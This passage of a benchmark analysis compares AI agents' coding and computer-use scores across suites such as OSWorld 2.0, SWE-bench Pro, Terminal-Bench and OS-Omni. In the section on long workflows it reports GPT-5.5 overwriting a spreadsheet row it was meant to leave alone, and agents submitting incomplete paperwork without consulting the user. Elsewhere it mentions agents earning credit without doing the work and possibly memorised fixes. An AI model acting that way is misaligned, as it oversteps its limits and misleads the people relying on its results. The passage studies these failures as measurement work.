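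In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) found a similarly small difference. They built software that let agents perform tasks such as moving through a simulated building, using either on-screen controls or text commands for the same operations. In four comparisons, the two interfaces' scores were within four points of each other, and each interface scored higher in two.

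Command-line agents have an advantage on tasks chosen to suit them. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 kinds of phone task that are awkward to do by tapping, such as deleting every file of a certain type or combining information from several apps. Their command-line agents scored between 60.7% and 68.9%, while the screen agents scored between 22.2% and 33.3%. The two groups used different models, so the interface can't explain the whole difference. But a benchmark built around the screen leaves out tasks that are awkward to do through the screen interface.

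The time-horizon estimates also give reason to doubt that the screen explains most of the gap. In the earlier worked example, Opus 4.8 had a coding horizon of 3.6 hours. For a model with that horizon, the same formula predicts about 98% success on a task of OSWorld's median length. GPT-5.5 passed only 79.1% of OSWorld's tasks when it worked entirely in code. The comparison is rough because it uses two different models, but it suggests that even when agents don't use the screen, short desktop tasks are harder for them than the tasks' length implies. Ambiguous instructions and unfamiliar applications may be part of the reason.

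The matched tasks rule out a large, consistent penalty for using the screen, at least for the models and tasks in these experiments. A penalty of a few points, about the size of the gap for Opus 4.8, remains possible. A command-line agent may lose points because of missing tools or graders designed for a GUI, and those losses could hide a real advantage of working in code.

### Why one date cannot show a rate

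Even a perfectly matched experiment would measure only the difference between the interfaces at the time of the test. Equal scores in 2026 could mean that screen use had improved faster and caught up, or that the two had always been equal. To tell which, researchers would need to run older and newer models on the same tasks through both interfaces.

Zhou and colleagues' results nearly allow this for commands. GPT-5.4 passed 24.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% with the same skills. But the experiment has no screen score for GPT-5.5, so this improvement can't be compared with progress in using the screen. WeaveBench covers several generations of GPT models, but their scores with a single interface are all so close to zero that they are almost useless for measuring progress.

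Some older evidence suggests that the screen used to matter more. In early 2025, the best average score in *Programming with Pixels* was 10.2% when agents did software engineering with only a mouse and keyboard, and 46.8% when they could also edit files and run shell commands directly. This gap of almost 37 points is far larger than those in Aggarwal and Welleck's later experiment. The tasks are so different, however, that subtracting one gap from the other wouldn't give a rate of progress.

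Aggarwal and Welleck, who also wrote *Programming with Pixels*, cite another of their studies as showing that the gap between screen-only and API-assisted agents narrowed over successive Claude models. Comparing generations can show rates of improvement, and this comparison suggests that screen use was improving faster. However, it covers only one developer's models, and it would be more convincing if other researchers found the same pattern on ordinary desktop tasks.

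## Repeating the comparison on newer and different suites

If AI agents are better at coding than at using a computer, the difference should also appear on other benchmarks. On the successors to the two original benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a gap of almost 49 points, compared with about 5 on the older pair. But SWE-bench Pro came out nine months before OSWorld 2.0, and benchmark builders usually want tasks that current models can't yet do. Between suites of similar age, the gap is much smaller and sometimes reverses.

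### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer problems than SWE-bench Verified, and the best score at its release in September 2025 was 23.3%. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 80.3%, according to figures R&D World collected from Anthropic's technical documents. The score rose 57 points in less than nine months. Scores on SWE-bench Verified took about 15 months to rise from 33.2% to 80.9%.

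OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which makes the last part of the rise hard to interpret. If broken tasks were always impossible, no model could score much above 70%, yet three Anthropic models have scored between 77.8% and 80.3%. If Anthropic used the public tasks, Mythos 5 must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. As with SWE-bench Verified, it could have done so by remembering the fixes or by guessing well, and some of the broken tasks may have tests that are too lenient. The rise to Opus 4.8's 69.2%, a gain of 46 points in about eight months, is less affected.

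### A desktop task that takes an hour and a half

In one *OSWorld 2.0* workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, fill in an old-fashioned web form, find the right amounts in emailed receipts, match them with bank charges, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can change the task while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim.

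To make such tasks repeatable, XLANG Lab and its collaborators host 31 websites themselves, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. This avoids the changes to live websites that broke some of the original OSWorld tasks. Another language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts. Scripts then test the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. A model judges what scripts can't, such as whether an email suits its purpose, but these judgments account for only 11.5% of the total score.

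The changing environments and the simulated user, though the most distinctive features, can't explain most of the failures. The researchers tagged only 10 of the 108 tasks as having a changing environment and 6 as needing a question to the user, while Opus 4.8 failed about 86 tasks in its best run. Far more tasks require an agent to combine information from several sources (46), work precisely with shapes and layouts (45) or work out something unstated (43).

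Scores have risen quickly since the release. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. On 23 November 2026, the top entry was Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, which completed 44.33% of tasks in full, more than twice Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

A second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort shows only 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference. The model appears twice at every effort level, so the entries may come from two rounds of testing, perhaps on different releases of the benchmark. The 44.33% also isn't a whole number of tasks out of 108. It matches 43 out of 97, which suggests 11 tasks were missing from the run. If Opus 5 had failed all 11, its score would be 39.8%. A range of 30% to 45% is a safer summary of Opus 5's completion rate than the top figure alone.

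### Partial scores and completed tasks

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, covering only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same tasks with the same scoring, Opus 5 has 70.2%, so Astra leads by 2.4 points. The 28-point gap between Astra's 72.6% and Opus 5's 44.33% overstates that lead because the two figures differ in both scoring and tasks.

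Epoch AI defines the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints an agent satisfies, while binary completion requires satisfying every checkpoint in a task. With 27 equally weighted checkpoints, a single mistake lowers a task's partial score by less than 4 percentage points but makes the whole task count as failed in binary scoring. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each checkpoint would have a partial score of 97% but complete only about 44% of tasks. Opus 5 completed that many with a much lower partial score because its mistakes were concentrated in some of the tasks.

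There is no fixed conversion between the two scores, as these results show:

| System | Partial score | Binary completion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5, second-highest effort | 73.1% | 33.3% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 77.7% | 44.3% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
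| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Steel.dev |

Astra's partial score is closest to those of two systems that completed 28% and 33% of tasks. Astra's completion rate could fall outside that range, since the offline tasks may be easier or harder than the full set. Fable 5.1's scores need a separate caveat because Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for that run.

Mixing the two scores would also distort the comparison with coding, because SWE-bench gives no partial credit. Using Opus 4.8's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 would shrink the gap with its SWE-bench Pro score from 49 points to 14, but only because the partial score counts unfinished work.

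### Why agents fail the long workflows

XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that agents could usually carry out individual actions but lost track of the overall task. In one workflow, an agent processes purchase requests and records the approved ones in a spreadsheet. A chat message overrides one of the rules while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents often kept following the old rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed one approval.

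Other agents submitted incomplete visa paperwork instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Many finished a job without checking the result, and some noticed a mistake but didn't fix it. The models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them.

Most of these failures have little to do with operating a screen. A programmer who forgets a requirement or doesn't test a change would fail in the same way. OSWorld 2.0's low scores are therefore evidence of weakness on long, complicated tasks as well as on computer use. The interface does cause a few failures, such as when pop-ups move, but only six tasks have interfaces that keep changing like this.

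*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold designed for this weakness. One copy of the model keeps a written record of the task and sets the next step, a second carries it out, and a third checks the result before the record changes. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus, the scaffold raised the score on OSWorld 2.0 from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. It also raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%.

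The gains on both suites suggest that losing track of a task hurts agents' performance in a terminal as well as on a desktop. The OSWorld 2.0 result is weaker evidence, because the new scaffold could use the command line as well as the screen. The 2.8% came from the benchmark team's run, in which the model controlled the mouse and keyboard.

### OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has longer tasks than the original OSWorld, but the best models do far better on it than on OSWorld 2.0. Its 305 tasks have an average of nine subgoals, which an agent must complete in order. The typical task uses three or four applications, compared with one or two in OSWorld. Some tasks run on unusual versions of Linux.

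A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marks which subgoals the agent completed, using screenshots from each run. A task counts only if the agent completed every subgoal that people had judged possible, so the headline score is closer to binary completion than to partial credit. Opus 4.8 scored 77.7%, Opus 4.7 76.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 76.4% and Opus 5 75.7%.

The abstract contrasts Opus 5's 75.7% with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld, but the 83.4% is Opus 4.8's score. Opus 4.8 itself drops 5.7 points, not the 7.7 implied by the abstract's comparison. Weaker models drop much more. MiniMax M3 falls from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, so its OSWorld score greatly overstated how well it would handle longer tasks and unfamiliar systems.

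Recent progress also looks different on OSWorld-Pro and OSWorld 2.0. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, the OSWorld-Pro score fell by one point, well within sampling error, while binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 18.2% to either 31.4% or 44.3%. Grading errors by OSWorld-Pro's judge could be masking some progress. The judge agrees with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, but a task has about nine of them. If the errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right on fewer than 60% of tasks. Errors probably cluster in the same tasks, so the true share should be higher, but the best models may already be near the highest score this method can measure.

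### Six platforms instead of one

Most of the computer-use results discussed so far, including those from OSWorld, come from tests on Ubuntu. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks for each of six platforms, plus 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. To keep the platforms comparable, they adjusted the tasks so that a person would need a similar number of steps on each. The table compares people with the best model on each platform.

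| Platform | People | Best model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) | +21.2 |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | +10.6 |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | +8.7 |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | −11.7 |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | −25.6 |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) | −33.5 |

With only 48 tasks per platform, the differences on the web, Android and Windows could be due to chance, but those on Linux, macOS and iOS are too large for that. The web tasks also ran in a browser on Ubuntu, so agents did best on the system that OSWorld uses.

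This is likely because developers have trained their models mostly on Linux. Anyone can run thousands of copies of Ubuntu for free, while macOS and iOS need Apple hardware. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trouble with unusual Linux systems. Whatever the cause, an OSWorld score is a poor guide to how well an agent would use an iPhone or a Mac.

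Coding scores may be just as narrow. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, and a suite that scored each programming language separately might show equally large differences. OS-Omni therefore weakens the claim that agents have nearly mastered computer use, but it doesn't show that coding skills transfer to new settings better than computer-use skills do.

Overall, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68.5% and people scored 77.3%. That average gives the 12 combined tasks as much weight as each set of 48. By simple count, Opus 5.5 solved 200 of the 300 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 201. People took 201 seconds per task on average, so most of these tasks are much closer in length to OSWorld's than to OSWorld 2.0's.

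### Terminal-Bench and other coding suites

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works from a command line in an isolated environment. Claude Fable 5's score depended heavily on the version of the benchmark. It scored 84.3% on version 2.1, 34.1% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. Because the model was the same, the 50-point drop from version 2.1 to 3.0 reflects changes in the tasks and perhaps the scaffold.

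The versions differ in subject as well as difficulty. Snorkel AI describes version 3.0 as covering seven domains, and the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes its tasks as business workflows. The article gives Opus 5 a score of 43.5%, slightly above Snorkel AI's 42.7%. Versions 4.0 and 4.1 concentrate on software engineering. Their maintainers keep updating the tasks, which makes it harder for models to have memorised the answers but means that a score needs a date as well as a version number. By late November 2026, Opus 5.5 had reached 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on version 4.1.

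Fable 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified might have been an effect of scores close to the ceiling. Two newer suites, SWE-bench Pro and APEX-SWE, leave more room at the top. Fable 5 leads by 10.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. On APEX-SWE, which tests how well agents connect software systems and diagnose faults in them, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for Opus 4.8, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. The improvement in coding therefore seems to be real. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, the lead is only 1.6 points, the same as on OSWorld-Verified.

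Coding suites can also have very low top scores. SWE-bench CLI tests models on changes that span several files in open-source projects, and the best score in late November was 16.6%, by Opus 5.5. Someone who knew only this result and the same model's 68.5% on OS-Omni would conclude that AI was far better at using a computer than at coding.

### How the choice of tasks affects a new benchmark's scores

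A benchmark that every model passes is useless for comparing models, so benchmark makers have good reason to look for harder tasks. Shen and colleagues say they plan to release OS-Omni in sets of 300 tasks, each set harder than the last. XLANG Lab and its collaborators screened their task ideas for complexity, then ran leading agents on the tasks to find ways of earning credit without doing the work. Closing those loopholes makes the test more accurate but also lowers the initial scores.

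Some ways of selecting tasks can create the appearance of progress where there is none. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of solving any task, and researchers run it once on 200 tasks and keep the 100 or so that it fails, its score on that set is zero. If they run the same agent again, it will solve about half of the set. None of the benchmarks discussed here is known to have selected tasks in exactly this way, but any selection that depends on current models' failures would have a weaker version of the same effect.

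Old benchmarks can become too easy to distinguish between strong agents. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents on 50 OSWorld tasks and 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, with partial credit on both. On OSWorld, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at maximum effort and GPT-6 Astra at high effort both scored 89.6%. On OSWorld 2.0, Kimi K3 scored 28.5% and Astra 75.0%. Dong and colleagues report that the phone benchmark AndroidWorld has also reached a "saturation point", at least for specialised agents on simpler, single-app tasks.

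Some new computer-use suites have high scores. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Astra on samples from two other 2026 suites. Astra's best partial scores were 93.6% on MyPCBench, which simulates one person's files and accounts, and 94.2% on CUA-World, which has long tasks. OSWorld 2.0 is therefore unusually hard, and its score shouldn't be used to represent computer use as a whole.

### Level, lag and rate across the suites

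The table brings the main results together. It gives an older model's score where one is available, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Suite | Work | Human time per task | Older score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Coding | Days for some tasks | 23.3% (Sep 2025) | 80.3%, Claude Mythos 5 (Jun 2026) | Deng and Da; R&D World |
| APEX-SWE | Coding | — | 41.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.5%, Claude Fable 5 (Jun 2026) | Mercor |
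| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command line | — | 82.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.0%, Claude Mythos 5 (Jun 2026) | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command line | — | 34.1%, Claude Fable 5 | 42.7%, Claude Opus 5 (by Nov 2026) | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | — | 44.5%, Claude Fable 5 | 64.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 (by Nov 2026) | OpenAI; *OSWorld 2.0* |
| SWE-bench CLI | Coding | — | — | 16.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 (by Nov 2026) | *OSWorld 2.0* |
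| OSWorld 2.0, binary | Desktop and web | 1.6 hours (median) | 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 (Jun 2026) | 44.3%, Claude Opus 5, or 31.4% in a second entry (by Nov 2026) | *OSWorld 2.0*; *OSWorld 2.0* |
| OSWorld-Pro | Linux desktop | — | 76.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 (Sep 2026) | Wang and colleagues |
| OS-Omni | Six platforms | 201 seconds (mean) | — | 68.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 (Nov 2026) | Shen and colleagues |

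The gap between coding and computer use depends on which scores are compared. Opus 5 scores 31% or 44% on OSWorld 2.0, about 43% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 52.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so coding is either about 20 points ahead or roughly level. Opus 5.5 scores higher on OS-Omni than on any coding suite in the table that has a score for it, but OS-Omni's tasks take people only a few minutes. Most of the coding suites with published scores have no human completion times, so it isn't possible to correct for task length across the whole table.

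The best scores on the two successor benchmarks were 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Both are first scores on new benchmarks, so the nine months between them mostly measure the time between two publication dates. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the earlier lag of 5 to 12 months has continued, even though it falls within that range. If XLANG Lab had released OSWorld 2.0 a year earlier, its first score would have been lower and the apparent lag quite different.

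A lag estimated from human working time depends less on release dates. By the rough method used earlier, Opus 5's scores on OSWorld 2.0 correspond to a computer-use horizon of about 40 or 75 minutes. METR's software horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was 60 minutes. Opus 5 was available by September 2026, so computer use reached this level up to a year and a half after software did. This lag is shorter than METR's earlier estimate of two years, but the difference is well within the method's uncertainty.

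Rates of improvement differ as much as levels. SWE-bench Pro gained about 0.30 log-odds a month from its release to Mythos 5. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 gained at least 0.35 log-odds a month if the higher score for Opus 5 is right, and at least 0.18 if the lower one is. Computer use could therefore have been improving faster or more slowly than coding, depending on which score is right for that one leaderboard entry.

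Comparing two models from one developer avoids some of these problems. OpenAI reports scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The partial score on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 rose by 6.9 points. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose by 20.6 points, which would make progress in coding look about three times as fast as progress in computer use. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the score rose by only 1.4 points, which would make progress in coding look about one-fifth as fast. The gains on the two coding suites differ from each other more than either differs from the gain on the computer-use suite.
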